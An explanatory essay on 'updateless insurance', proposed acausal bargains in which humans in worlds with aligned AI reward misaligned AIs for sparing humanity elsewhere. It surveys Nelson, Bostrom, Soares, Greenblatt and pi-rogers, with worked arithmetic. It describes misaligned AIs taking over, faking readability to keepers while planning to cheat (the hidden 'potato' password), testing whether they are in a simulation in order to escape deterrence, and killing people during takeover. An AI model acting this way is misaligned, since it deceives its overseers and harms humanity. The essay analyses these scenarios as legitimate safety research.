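# How large a share of resources humans could expect from updateless insurance between aligned and misaligned AI outcomes

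## The question, its terms and its origins before 2022

Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed updateless insurance, a bargain between different possible histories of the world. In some of these histories, the winning worlds, humans end up with an AI that shares their goals. In the others, the losing worlds, control goes to a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers and humanity would endorse. Under the bargain, the winners give some of their resources to the goals a misaligned AI would have had, and the misaligned AI in a losing world leaves something for humans. The worlds exchange no messages or goods, so each party acts on a prediction of what the other does.

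The proposal has drawn interest because such an AI might have to give up very little to spare humanity. By taking over, it would gain the reachable resources, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever get to. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), uses an illustrative figure of 10¹¹ galaxies. If each holds roughly 10¹¹ stars, leaving humans the solar system would mean giving up about one star in 10²². Even a weak reason could be enough to justify that. People disagree about whether a bargain across worlds gives the AI any reason at all, and whether it could secure humans more than the solar system.

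### Three quantities

Much of the debate runs together three quantities, and an argument that settles one of them may leave the others untouched.

The payout is the share of reachable resources that humans receive in losing worlds, and the premium is the share they give up in winning worlds in exchange. The expected share is the average human share across winning and losing worlds, weighted by probability. Suppose humans have a one in five chance of aligning their AI, keep everything except a premium of one billionth in the winning worlds, and receive one star in 10²² in the losing worlds. Their expected share is 20 percent minus about two ten-billionths of reachable resources, which is slightly lower than it would be without the insurance. Nearly all of it comes from the winning worlds. But in the losing worlds, which are four out of five, whether humans have anywhere to live depends on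 the insurance.

The chance that people now alive survive is separate from the share of resources humans receive. An AI might kill everyone during its takeover and later set a galaxy aside for new humans, or it might spare everyone but confine them to the Earth, which is almost none of the available resources. Bostrom noted that even alien AIs that wished humanity well might know nothing about the individuals on Earth, and so have trouble helping them directly. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposed compensating misaligned AIs chiefly so that his friends and their children would live, and asked mainly for the Earth in return. He granted that losing the rest of the universe would still be a huge tragedy if value grows in proportion to resources.

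### Counterfactual mugging

A misaligned AI that kept its side of the bargain would give something up in a world where it will get nothing in return. Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a small-scale version of this predicament. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have handed over the $100 after tails. The player first hears of the game when Omega says that the coin has landed tails and asks for the money.

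| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The policy of paying yields an average of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Ex ante, before the player learns how the coin fell, paying is therefore better by $4,950. Ex post, once the player knows the coin landed tails, paying is worse by $100, because the player could have received the $10,000 only on heads.

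A player who knew of the game beforehand could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if they refused Omega, and would then pay after tails to avoid the penalty. Nesov rules this out by having the player learn of the game too late. He also stipulates that the deal will never recur, so a reputation for paying has no value. Finally, the coin is deterministic: it falls the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds that one reading of quantum mechanics describes, so the player can't justify paying by the winnings of copies in other worlds. Updateless insurance may be an easier case in this respect. If the winning worlds exist as other branches of reality, the AI's goals are better served there, but it is still unclear whether the AI cares about gains in places it can never reach.

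One commenter under the post offered a more everyday version. A prize company has two $100 tickets left, one of them worth $10,000, and calls while you are out. Your friend Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Most people feel that they owe Bob the $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 in expectation when he bought it. Other commenters answered that Bob is a friend whose future favours are worth having, while Omega will never come back. They added that it is unclear whether Bob would have given a winning ticket to someone who would not have repaid him for a losing one. The example makes the ex ante view feel natural partly because it restores the continuing relationship that Nesov had removed.

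Decision theories give different answers. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its act can cause, and after tails, paying causes a loss of $100. Evidential decision theory counts whatever the act is evidence for, but the agent already has conclusive evidence of tails, so LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives "no" as the answer under both theories. Updateless decision theory (UDT) gives "yes", because it holds that an agent should choose the policy that looks best from its prior, the probabilities it held before learning which situation it was in, and keep following that policy afterwards. Writers usually credit the theory to Wei Dai, whose post *Towards a New Decision Theory* appeared on LessWrong in 2009, a few months after Nesov's.

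The name "updateless" misleads some readers. An updateless agent still acts differently in different circumstances, paying after tails and collecting after heads. But it keeps its policy even when it knows that it is on the losing side. A commenter on Nesov's post explained that such an agent acts as its past self would have committed it to act in that situation.

Much therefore depends on the prior. Another commenter invented No-mega, a being who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Let p be the chance of meeting No-mega and 1 − p the chance of meeting Omega. With Nesov's stakes, the paying policy is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and the refusing policy 10,000 × p, so paying is better only while p is below about 33 percent. Defenders of paying replied that the player in Nesov's story is facing Omega, while nothing in the story establishes that No-mega exists. That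 reply works for the puzzle because the story specifies who is making the offer. A misaligned AI would have no such specification, so it would have to estimate how many of the worlds in its prior reward mercy towards humans and how many reward something else.

UDT is a kind of logical decision theory (LDT), on which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Another kind is functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares argued in 2022 that decision theory does not get humans a good outcome from a misaligned AI. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), illustrates the theory with a prisoner and her clone. Each gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A causal reasoner confesses,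 because confessing shortens her own sentence whatever the clone does, and so both serve five years. A functional reasoner considers what would happen if her decision theory recommended silence. Her clone uses the same theory and would stay silent too, so both would serve one year.

Schwarz thinks that functional decision theory goes badly wrong in another case, where someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, with no chance of ever facing the demand again. The theory tells the victim to refuse, because people who refuse attract fewer blackmailers. Schwarz objects that this victim already has a blackmailer, so never meeting one is no longer an option. He argues that whether functional reasoners end up better off depends on how outcomes are compared. Within the blackmail case, the causal reasoner does far better. Over a lifetime, the functional reasoner may do better by meeting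 fewer blackmailers, though not in a world where somebody sets out to punish users of functional decision theory. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict on the one-dollar case from neutral premises.

He also raises a technical difficulty that the theory's developers list as its main open question. A decision theory's recommendation in a given problem is a mathematical fact. Asking what would follow if it recommended something else means supposing a mathematical falsehood, and in ordinary logic anything follows from such a falsehood. Until someone supplies a method for reasoning under such suppositions, the theory lacks exact instructions for the cases it was built to handle.

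Both parts of this dispute matter for insurance. The AI in a losing world is in the same position as the player after the coin lands tails, and a causal reasoner in that position keeps all its resources. An LDT reasoner might give some up, but the same reasoning that leads it to honour a good bargain also leads it to ignore blackmail.

### Trade, measure and returns

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties that cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other does. For example, a civilization that wants gardens and an AI too far away to contact that wants paperclips might each make a little of what the other wants, because each has worked out that the other will do so only if it does the same. The trade depends on this condition, because if one side would give regardless, the other would gain nothing by giving in return.

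Measure is the weight of a world or branch in a multiverse, and it plays the role that probability plays for a single world. If a quantum event has one outcome in branches that make up nine tenths of the total weight, those branches have measure 0.9. In an acausal trade, measure determines how much each side has to offer, because a promise made in a world with very little weight is worth little to a party that weighs all worlds by its prior.

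An agent with linear returns values each extra unit of resources equally. A paperclip maximizer, for example, values the billionth galaxy's worth of paperclips as much as the first. An agent with diminishing returns values each extra unit less than the one before. A person might give almost anything for one habitable planet but very little for a second billion of them. This difference makes a deal possible, because people with diminishing returns can give up planets they would barely miss in the winning worlds in exchange for one planet in the losing worlds. The terms they could get depend on the measure of each kind of world and on what the AI values.

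Updateless insurance resembles counterfactual mugging, with the misaligned AI in the position of the player after tails, a planet in place of the $100, and the winners in place of Omega. Nesov stipulates that Omega is honest, has $10,000 to give, and predicts the player's choice. The winners, by contrast, would have to work out what an AI that never existed in their world would have done, and then want to reward it.

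### From deterrence to payment

The idea began as a way to deter an AI, and its closest precursor is a thought experiment about a human villain. In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Adam Elga imagined that Dr. Evil, safe in his fortress, learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil cannot tell whether he is the duplicate. Rolf Nelson noted in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) that Elga concluded a rational Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred, and was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion.

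Nelson had proposed a similar scheme for AI earlier in 2007, on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence. In his example, a rogue AI appears in 2040, wants only to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places, and is about to turn the Earth into computer hardware to do it. People in 2007 can publicly promise that, if history goes well instead, they will ask a friendly AI to build a copy of the rogue and give it the observations the rogue would have had. They will shut the copy down before it finishes its calculation if it moves to destroy humanity, and let it finish if it reforms. A real rogue AI that has read this promise cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy, and may behave well to be safe.

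Nelson gave a numerical example of the scheme on his blog that autumn. Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. One would succeed and the other would build a dangerous machine by mistake, but nobody knows which, so they toss a coin for the job. Suppose Alice is the competent one. She announces that, if she wins the toss, her AI will create the machine Bob would have built, place it in a simulation of the world it would have seen, and cut off its reward unless it leaves people reasonable freedom. Nelson scores a ruthless takeover at 1 for Bob's machine and a grudgingly friendly one at 0.999. If the machine assigns probability q to being in Alice's simulation, ruthlessness earns it 1 − q on average, while restraint earns it 0.999 either way. It should therefore choose restraint whenever q is above one in a thousand.

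Whether q would be that high depends on how the machine forms its beliefs. Nelson used a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learner, which halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in the computer program that generates it. The two explanations here are almost the same program, except that one has to pick out the first powerful AI ever to exist in its world and the other the second. The simulation explanation can be about ten bits longer before its probability falls below one in a thousand.

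Like counterfactual mugging, this scheme has a coin toss and two branches, but Nelson's machine does not know how the toss came out, so it needs no updateless reasoning. An AI that calculates in the ordinary way and cares only about its own reward still has reason to hold back. Nesov's player knows that the coin fell tails, so it can justify paying only by appeal to its policy. The two cases become similar if Omega predicts by running a copy of the player, because anyone Omega asks for $100 might then be the copy. Matolcsi treats simulation and acausal trade as basically the same proposal described in two ways. They differ once an AI has satisfied itself that it is not in a simulation, because a deal based on doubt then lapses unless the AI has already bound itself, but a deal based on updatelessness still holds.

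Nelson thought the plan had a small chance of working, though not a negligible one given the stakes, and he listed ways it could fail. The AI might destroy the world before considering that it could be in a simulation. Its makers might program in the axiom that its world is real, or evolution might produce the same axiom in a machine that nobody designed. The AI might create many simulated copies of itself, or have a goal that refers only to things outside any simulation, or a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it. He remarked that in several of these cases the AI would be behaving irrationally in one sense, since AIs in its position would do better on average if they took the possibility of simulation seriously. This remark applies the ex ante standard, which Nesov's post put to a sharp test more than a year later.

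In the comments under that list, Nelson (2007) relayed an emailed objection that the winners might not credibly have the resources to simulate a given AI. The AI could deliberately use more computing power to test whether its universe had a limit, and the simulators might be unable to deter the test or fake the result. A commenter also suggested that an AI might value outcomes as fractions of the largest possible payoff, and so care little about any small share of the total.

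In November 2007 Nelson had already proposed a limit on what the winners would spend. His "Open Promise" committed its signers to keep whichever promise a future AI judged would have been most useful for them to make beforehand. The promise could use no more than about one hundred-thousandth of their resources, and it had to raise humanity's expected utility by at least the same proportion, for instance by cutting the chance of destruction from 50 percent to under 49.9995 percent. It could be a promise either to reward an AI or to punish one, and the cap works as an early version of the premium.

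Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the simulation idea to a wider audience as "anthropic capture". *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave in the way its simulators will reward. The guide lists this among methods for limiting what an AI can do, alongside confining it, weakening it and setting tripwires for it. Like Nelson's scheme, anthropic capture relies on the AI's uncertainty about whether it is real, with the emphasis on reward.

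In December of the same year, Bostrom's paper on Hail Mary approaches made trade central. Hail Mary approaches are his term for fallback plans in case nobody works out in time how to give an AI the right values. Bostrom suggested building an AI that wants, besides its main goal, a "cookie" to exist in every region of the universe. A cookie is something trivial, such as a particular one-megabyte file. Alien superintelligences could make cookies with almost no resources in places the AI could never reach. In return, the AI would give them some influence over what it did in its own region, and any of them that cared about the species that build AIs could use that influence to benefit humans.

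Bostrom considers an AI that controls 10¹¹ galaxies and whose utility is its success at making paperclips multiplied by 1 + 0.1f, where f is the fraction of alien AIs that build the cookie. He states that it would give up as many as 10⁹ galaxies to raise f by one percentage point. His formula gives a tenth of that, because the increase raises utility by about 0.1 percent, which is worth about 10⁸ galaxies. He then supposes that the aliens capture 1 percent of the gains from trade, that 1 percent of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values hold 1 percent of the decision power among that group. His figures leave a thousand galaxies for humans. The corrected figure is a hundred, or one billionth of the total, which is still vastly more than a single planet.

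In this design, aliens would reward the AI, and programmers have to give it a taste for cookies before anything goes wrong. Bostrom doubted that an ordinary paperclip maximizer would trade, because it might value only the paperclips it had made itself or discount far-fetched hypotheses about other worlds. Updateless insurance would instead be a deal between an unmodified misaligned AI and humans in the outcomes where AI is aligned.

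There were several reasons to favour rewarding such an AI over threatening it. LDT reasoners, the most likely to take part in acausal trade, also refuse blackmail. Readers of Nelson's scheme on LessWrong had also noticed that an AI could make itself unable to understand threats before it looked at the outside world, so anyone who simulated it would find that threats could not deter it. This fails against a punisher who would carry out the threat regardless, but the two sides are then competing to commit first. An AI has no such motive to make itself unable to understand an offer that leaves it better off. Matolcsi also objected on moral grounds to harming another agent's goals as a means of pressure, and proposed that a simulated AI that spares its humans should receive ten real planets, while one that does not could expect, at best, a server to run on.

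A threat that succeeds requires its maker only to run the simulations needed to make it credible. Under a payment scheme, the winners must hand over real planets that they could have used themselves. Matolcsi concedes that giving up several planets to get one is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants as much value as possible summed over all worlds.

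## 2022: Soares argues that decision theory will not give humans nice things

Will Eden had suggested on Twitter that an AI bent on making paperclips might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies for game-theoretic reasons. Nate Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, used the tweet as an example of a mistake he often heard from people who knew about logical decision theory (LDT), who imagined that LDT agents are friendly to one another. Soares replied that such agents coordinate when it gets them more of what they want, and that a misaligned AI would gain nothing by sparing humans who had blundered into building it. Yudkowsky helped edit the post and wrote a few of its paragraphs.

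### Omicron and the cooperating rock

Soares begins with a variation on Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. In the original, Omega offers a player two boxes. Box B holds $1,000. Box A holds $1 million if Omega predicted that the player would take only box A, and nothing otherwise. If Omega predicts correctly with probability p, taking only box A is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The first figure is larger whenever p is above 0.5005, so an LDT agent takes only box A even if Omega's predictions are only slightly better than chance.

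In Soares's version, Omega's little sister Omicron puts $1 million in box A and $1,000 in box B without predicting anything. The LDT agent takes both boxes because the contents of box A don't depend on its choice. That dependence was its only reason for giving up the $1,000 in the original problem.

The same agent would cooperate with its own clone in a prisoner's dilemma, but would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock cooperates no matter what anyone does. Humans who unintentionally build a misaligned AI are like the rock. They have already given it the universe by the time it decides how to treat them, and they did so regardless of what it would decide.

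In some populations, however, an LDT agent would cooperate with rocks. Suppose 10 percent of the players it might meet are rocks, and the other 90 percent cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with rocks. The LDT agent then cooperates with rocks because doing so gets the other 90 percent to cooperate with it. How a misaligned AI would treat humans therefore depends not only on its decision theory but also on who else it expects to deal with and how much they have to offer.

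### A bargain over release

Soares rejects the objection that humans could secure half the universe by promising to release an AI they still have locked up. He expects that the AI would hack its keepers, or that some bureaucracy would let it out because a competitor was close behind, but he argues that the bargain would fail even without these problems.

A keeper might study the AI's code, not fully understand it, and put the chance that it will keep its word at 50 percent. Releasing it would then yield a quarter of the universe on average, which may look better than waiting for the next laboratory's AI. But by the same reasoning, the keeper would also release a treacherous AI that looked the same, so the AI loses nothing by breaking its word and gets twice as many paperclips.

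Soares doesn't write out the condition under which an AI does better by handing over the agreed share, but it follows from simple algebra. Let s be the share of the universe that the AI is supposed to hand over, and let ε be the probability that the keeper can tell whether this particular AI will do so, and would keep it locked up if not. An AI that hands over the share ends up with 1 − s. An AI that intends to cheat gets everything unless the keeper catches it, for an average of 1 − ε. Handing over the share is therefore better for the AI only if ε is greater than s. If the share is half the universe, the keeper needs a better than even chance of correctly predicting what the AI will do in the distant future.

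An honest AI would want its keeper to be able to read its mind, but Soares argues that an AI would have an even stronger incentive to look readable while planning to cheat. As long as nobody understands the numbers that make up its mind, a cheat could offer the same evidence of honesty. He imagines an AI that hides a password, "potato", in an obscure part of its mind and cooperates only with those able to find it. The AI trades with alien superintelligences, which find the password, and gives nothing to humans, who miss it.

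A commenter raised a related point about competition between AIs. Suppose the first AI wants paperclips, the AI that would come next wants staples, and humans demand half the universe before they release the first. The first AI could refuse and let the second come into existence, if the second will agree to turn three quarters of the universe into paperclips and the rest into staples. Both AIs do better than under the human offer, and humans get nothing. Soares had listed the same danger more briefly, as underbidding by the next AI.

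The bargain would also require humans to check that the AI had bound itself to produce what they actually value, and Soares thinks that specifying this is as hard as a central part of the alignment problem. One reader objected that a superintelligence would know what people meant, perhaps better than they did, but agreed that it would be difficult to confirm that the AI had committed itself to the right concept.

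Anyone able to do all this checking would hardly need to bargain. They could keep the AI stored on disk unless it wrote the code for a second AI that would verifiably spend 0.1 percent of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what humans value. A commenter doubted that they could get such favorable terms, because all the AIs they might build would do better on average by jointly refusing anything less than an even split. If the commenter is right, humans would get a smaller share, but getting it would still depend mainly on their ability to do the checking.

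These arguments count against deals that people today might make with an AI they are about to release. They are weaker against updateless insurance, where humans in the world where alignment succeeded would judge what the AI did in the world where it failed. Those humans would have an aligned superintelligence to help them, so they might be able to read the AI's mind in a way that people today cannot. But if they would hand over planets without finding out whether the AI spares anyone, it has no reason to spare anyone, just as it has no reason to cooperate with a rock that always cooperates.

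It is also unclear how strong a connection an LDT agent needs to see between its own choice and someone else's. One commenter suggested that some agents might see themselves as linked to anything that reasons roughly as they do, and others only to near-perfect copies of themselves, and that the theory does not settle which view is right. The commenter still expected the looser link to give humans only an influence they could not steer, which would add more randomness to an already random outcome.

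### Dai and Yudkowsky on the older position

Wei Dai thought Yudkowsky was partly to blame for the belief Soares was attacking. Years earlier, in the comments under Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the two had disagreed about whether being clever can be a handicap. Dai's essay "Smart Losers" considered players who lose out because others foresee that they will defect whenever nobody is watching. Yudkowsky asked him to retract it, arguing that smart players would foresee this reaction and so make cooperation the smart thing to do, even in private.

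To Dai, this implied that a human could count on an LDT agent to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, and that if alignment turned out to be impossible, humanity should "cooperate" by building a misaligned superintelligence, which should cooperate in turn by treating people well. Yudkowsky, writing some fifteen years after the original argument, doubted that he had ever called advanced LDT agents friendly. He thought he would have said that they coordinate well with each other, "and not so with us". He said the "dumb players" in his old argument could simulate other players faithfully, and were dumb only in that they couldn't work out which rounds would be private. He had not realised that humans were under discussion, and he apologised for the possible misunderstanding. Dai replied by citing an old comment in which Yudkowsky had discussed how Dai, a human, was reasoning about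 a smart player.

Another participant objected that humanity's choice to build an AI can't be a move in a game of this kind, because humans can't make that choice depend on what the AI will do. Dai replied that the prisoner's dilemma never gave players that ability. Its inventors had each prisoner act without seeing the other's move, and Yudkowsky later suggested that players could get round this by simulating each other or by logical inference. The participants seem to have disagreed less than the length of the thread suggests. Dai concluded that Yudkowsky had once been too optimistic about how well humans could predict such agents, and he called the dispute a historical footnote.

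The old comment that Dai quoted partly supports each side. In it, Yudkowsky treats a human as a possible partner for an agent using timeless decision theory, his forerunner of the LDT family. But he also warns that the human will suffer if the agent works out that the human is predicting it wrongly, because the human's action then doesn't depend on what the agent decides. Soares's 2022 argument relied on the same condition, that the human's action depends on the agent's decision. If Yudkowsky changed his mind, it was about how close humans come to meeting that condition.

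### Simulations, rewards and threats

The remaining schemes that Soares rejects try to influence the AI by making it doubt whether it is in the real world. In one, programmers raise the AI in a series of increasingly realistic simulations, so that it keeps behaving well because it is never sure it has left them. Soares answers that the AI will know when it has. It can test for limited computing power, as in the objection that Nelson relayed, by solving problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring certain large numbers. It can also make extremely clever trades on the stock market and see whether the market reacts as it would if real people were trading. And the real world would be the first in which the AI could find a convincing account of how it came to exist.

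Soares accepts that some copies of any mind may be in simulations run by somebody else. But he sees no reason to think the simulators would reward kindness to humans in particular. They might equally reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for filling the universe with tiny corkscrews.

In a more careful scheme, similar to Nelson's, humans promise to run many copies of the AI later and reward the merciful ones with paperclips. Soares argues that this fails because the reward would come out of resources the AI had just given the humans. If the AI takes everything, it gets one universe's worth of paperclips. If it gives the humans half, and they spend 1 percent of the universe on its reward, it ends up with 0.51 of a universe's worth.

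This calculation depends on both halves of the deal being in one universe. Under updateless insurance, the winners' resources would not shrink if the AI in a losing world kept everything. Matolcsi later based his own proposal on that difference.

The last scheme assumes an AI that cares only about its own sensory reward. Humans who survive in a few possible futures would create enormous numbers of copies of it and give zero reward to any that betrayed them. Soares points out that getting an AI to care only about its sensory reward is itself an alignment problem. His main objection is that the scheme is a threat, since the humans would be spending their own resources to make the AI worse off, and LDT agents refuse threats as they refuse blackmail. He compares an AI that gives in and ends up as many copies with an average reward of 0.5 to one that refuses and very probably exists once with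 a reward of 1.

Humans might punish the AI even after it refused, but Soares thinks they would have to be ready to do so while knowing for certain that the punishment would achieve nothing. People who make the threat because it might work have no reason to carry it out once they see that it has failed. A few might be stubborn or confused enough to do it anyway, but an AI that gave in to them would encourage other agents to damage their own minds until they were just as stubborn, and then hide the evidence. Soares calls this his "pretty-strong guess" about the agents that actually exist. A commenter added that an AI about to take over is in a sense threatening humanity too, and that threats are hard to define exactly.

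### Whether the AI might spare a single star

Most of the post is about humans asking for half the universe, although Eden had suggested a few stars or galaxies. Near the end, Soares lets his imaginary opponent ask for one star system. By the condition above, the AI should give humans the share they ask for whenever that share is smaller than the chance that their decision to release it depended on its doing so. The thresholds below assume that about 10²² stars are within reach.

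| Share the AI would pay | Approximate number of stars | Paying is better if the chance of dependence is above |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 × 10²¹ | 1 in 2 |
| One millionth | 10¹⁶ | 1 in a million |
| One trillionth | 10¹⁰ | 1 in a trillion |
| One star | 1 | 1 in 10²² |

Soares thinks an AI could be sure enough that the humans were not reading its intentions. He puts the evidence required at about 75 coin tosses, or odds of roughly 1 in 4 × 10²². He thinks a superintelligence that spent a star's worth of resources on studying humans could scan their brains and see that they had been looking in the wrong place.

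His opponent finds this hard to believe, since people who inspected an AI would surely be at least slightly more likely to release a good one than a bad one. Soares agrees, but says that a particular AI's choice depends instead on whether the humans would have kept it locked up if it had exactly the same code but was going to cheat. His answer is plausible for that bargain, although a probability of 1 in 10²² allows almost no chance that the AI is mistaken about decision theory itself.

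Soares is less firm about AIs with diminishing returns and about compensation from third parties. If an AI's real goal were something like protecting its own reward signal, the last star would be worth little to it. He allows that such an AI might give humanity "a few kilograms of computronium" (matter arranged for computing), though he still guesses that it would not.

Soares also argues that friendly civilizations elsewhere would not buy humans half a universe. In exchange, they would have to make half a universe of paperclips, and paperclips take the fewest resources to make in the universe that the paperclip maximizer already controls. Flourishing civilizations likewise take the fewest resources to create where an aligned AI is in charge. But he concedes that some aliens might have so much matter, and so little use for the last of it, that they would trade some away for a few species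 to survive. He thinks it more straightforward to hope that the AI will store scans of human brains and sell them to aliens it meets at the edge of its territory.

A commenter then asked about the nearby branches of reality in which humanity succeeds at alignment. Soares first replied that the survivors would gain nothing by giving half their universe to paperclips in exchange for human flourishing in half of another, because they could use their own half for human flourishing instead. They would also struggle to work out which of many possible AIs had killed humans in the other branches, and their own branches might carry too little weight to secure even one star in return. But he conceded that they might spend some stars on a mixture of likely AI goals so that humans in many losing branches each got an asteroid, provided that transaction costs were low and returns diminished enough. This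 is updateless insurance with a very small payout, and he called its prospects "pretty dicey".

Elsewhere in the comments, Soares went further and said that humanity has friends in the multiverse willing to give it some nice things, though it is hard to guess how much. He would not call this trading with the AI. In his view, humans would have lost nearly everything within their reach and would be relying on the competence and compassion of strangers. He explained that he was claiming almost none of the universe humans could have reached would go to anything good, even if the misaligned AI used LDT.

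Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the post makes several correct points but misses its main target. He thought it somewhat likely that misaligned AIs would spend a tiny share of their resources, between a millionth and a trillionth, on what currently living humans want. He thought Soares had switched partway through from discussing tiny shares to discussing half the universe, and had nearly conceded the tiny shares when he returned to them. Greenblatt agreed in a footnote that decision theory gives humans no claim to a large share.

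His "tiny" is still much more than a single star, since even a trillionth would be ten billion stars. But Greenblatt did not expect even an AI that devoted this much to humans to be safe to live with. It might kill hundreds of millions of people during a conflict, or because it was racing other misaligned AIs, and then offer most of the rest a choice between being frozen and being killed.

Soares and Greenblatt are mainly discussing the payout. Soares is right that it would be a tiny fraction of reachable resources, and Greenblatt may be right that it would be enough to keep humans alive. Soares touches on the premium when he doubts that the survivors would trade half a universe for half a universe, but they might have to give up far less in a deal for an asteroid. Neither works out the expected share. With the one in five chance of success used earlier, a payout of one millionth in the losing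 worlds would raise the expected share from 20 percent to 20.00008 percent, before subtracting any premium.

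## The arithmetic of insurance between winning and losing worlds

In January 2024, the LessWrong user pi-rogers proposed a bargain that would give humans much more than Soares's asteroid, in the post *Even if we lose, we win*. A misaligned AI would give humans a share of the universe roughly equal to the weight of the winning worlds. If humans had a one in ten chance of aligning AI, they would get a tenth of every universe, whoever controlled it. After reading the comments, pi-rogers put the chance that the argument was right at about 50 percent.

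### Alice, Bob and the paperclip maximizer

The post lists four assumptions:

1. Humans have diminishing returns. They would prefer turning half the universe into a utopia for certain to an even chance of turning all of it into one.
2. Aligned AIs with diminishing returns have more total measure than AIs with diminishing returns that want the opposite of what humans want, such as suffering or the destruction of knowledge.
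3. AIs can predict the AIs of other possible worlds well enough to cooperate with them.
4. AIs use a decision theory, such as LDT, that allows cooperation between branches of reality. The author added this one in response to comments.

Elsewhere, the post adds that the misaligned AI must have diminishing returns too, and that each side must be indifferent to what the other produces, so that humans don't mind paperclips and the AI doesn't mind utopia.

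The central example is a game between Alice and Bob. Each has $10, and each one's utility is the natural logarithm of the money they hold, so going from $10 to $20 is worth as much as going from $20 to $40. They toss a fair coin, and the winner gets another $10. Without an agreement, each ends up with $10 or $20 with equal probability, for an expected utility of ½ log 10 + ½ log 20 = 2.649. If the winner pays the loser $5, each ends up with $15 for certain, for a utility of log 15 = 2.708. Neither has more money on average, so they gain only by removing the risk. Removing it is worth about 86 cents to each of them, because a certain $14.14 would give the same utility as the gamble.

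Pi-rogers argues that if Alice and Bob know each other's source code, they can keep to this agreement without talking, even after the coin has landed. The winner pays after working out that the loser would have paid if the coin had landed the other way. Pi-rogers expects such agents to settle on a fair split, in which each receives what they would have had on average. With a weighted coin, the winner would pay in proportion to the loser's chance of winning.

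In the post's example of an unfair agreement, Alice pays $6 when she wins and receives $4 when she loses, which leaves her with $14 for certain. She would refuse this even if she cared nothing about fairness, because she does slightly better with no agreement. But any certain amount between $14.14 and $15.86 for Alice, with Bob getting the rest of the $30, leaves both better off than with no agreement. Choosing among these amounts requires some further principle.

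The same reasoning applies if an aligned AI takes Alice's place in 10 percent of worlds and a paperclip maximizer with logarithmic utility takes Bob's place in the other 90 percent. Each AI turns its universe into 10 percent utopia and 90 percent paperclips. Humans therefore get a tenth of the universe in worlds where the paperclip maximizer wins, in exchange for giving up nine tenths of it in worlds where the aligned AI wins.

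Alice and Bob still have $10 when they lose, but humans and the paperclip maximizer would have nothing, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If we took logarithmic utility literally, either side would accept any deal, however bad, that kept it from ending up with nothing. Square roots are easier to work with because they also grow more and more slowly but are zero at zero.

Several commenters were unconvinced, and one pointed out that a losing world gains exactly as much utopia as a winning world gives up, so that "even if we win we lose". The author agreed that the total would stay the same or might even fall, but much preferred a universe that was one tenth utopia to a 90 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of utopia everywhere. The author compared the deal to insurance, which costs money on average but raises expected utility. The commenter was right that the deal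 doesn't increase total resources, and the author was right that it can still benefit people who get diminishing returns from them.

Another commenter objected that nobody knows how acausal bargaining works among superintelligences. The more sophisticated ones might exploit the rest by winning commitment races, in which each side tries to bind itself first so that the other has to adapt. This mainly threatens the fair split. If Bob could bind himself to refuse anything below $15.85, Alice would have to choose between a certain $14.15 and a gamble worth $14.14 to her.

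On the fourth assumption, one participant in the thread expected any superintelligence to adopt a decision theory that allows these trades, because doing so would help it achieve more of its goals. Another replied that an AI that starts out with causal decision theory (CDT) would rewrite itself to use a different theory, known on LessWrong as "Son of CDT". Such an AI would commit only to bargains whose benefits it could still cause, which rules out bargains with worlds that have already diverged from its own.

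### What the winners would have to pay

A tenth of the universe is far more than most proposals involve. A general calculation shows what smaller payouts would require as well. The calculation is illustrative, and none of the writers discussed here presents it in this form.

Let p be the combined weight of the winning worlds, with 1 − p for the losing worlds. Let s be the payout and q the premium. The AI's goals gain q in the winning worlds and lose s in the losing ones. An AI with linear returns that chooses its policy from its prior will therefore accept the deal if

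pq ≥ (1 − p)s.

The lowest premium it will accept is q = s(1 − p)/p. Humans keep 1 − q in the winning worlds and receive s in the losing worlds, so their expected share is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)s = p − [pq − (1 − p)s].

The AI accepts only if the quantity in square brackets is zero or more. The expected human share is therefore at most p, which is what humans would have expected without insurance.

The winners can't give up more than everything they have, so q is at most 1 and the payout is at most p/(1 − p). If p is 0.2, humans could get up to a quarter of each losing world by giving up all of each winning world. If p is 0.5 or more, they could get any share of each losing world, including all of it.

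In a 2024 discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt suggested that one part in 100 million of expected resources should be enough to keep the AI from killing humans. The table shows the resources a payout of that size would require.

| Weight of winning worlds (p) | Lowest premium for a payout of 1 in 100 million | Largest payout the winners could afford |
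|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 100 million | Everything |
| 0.1 | 9 in 100 million | About 11 percent |
| 0.001 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 0.1 percent |
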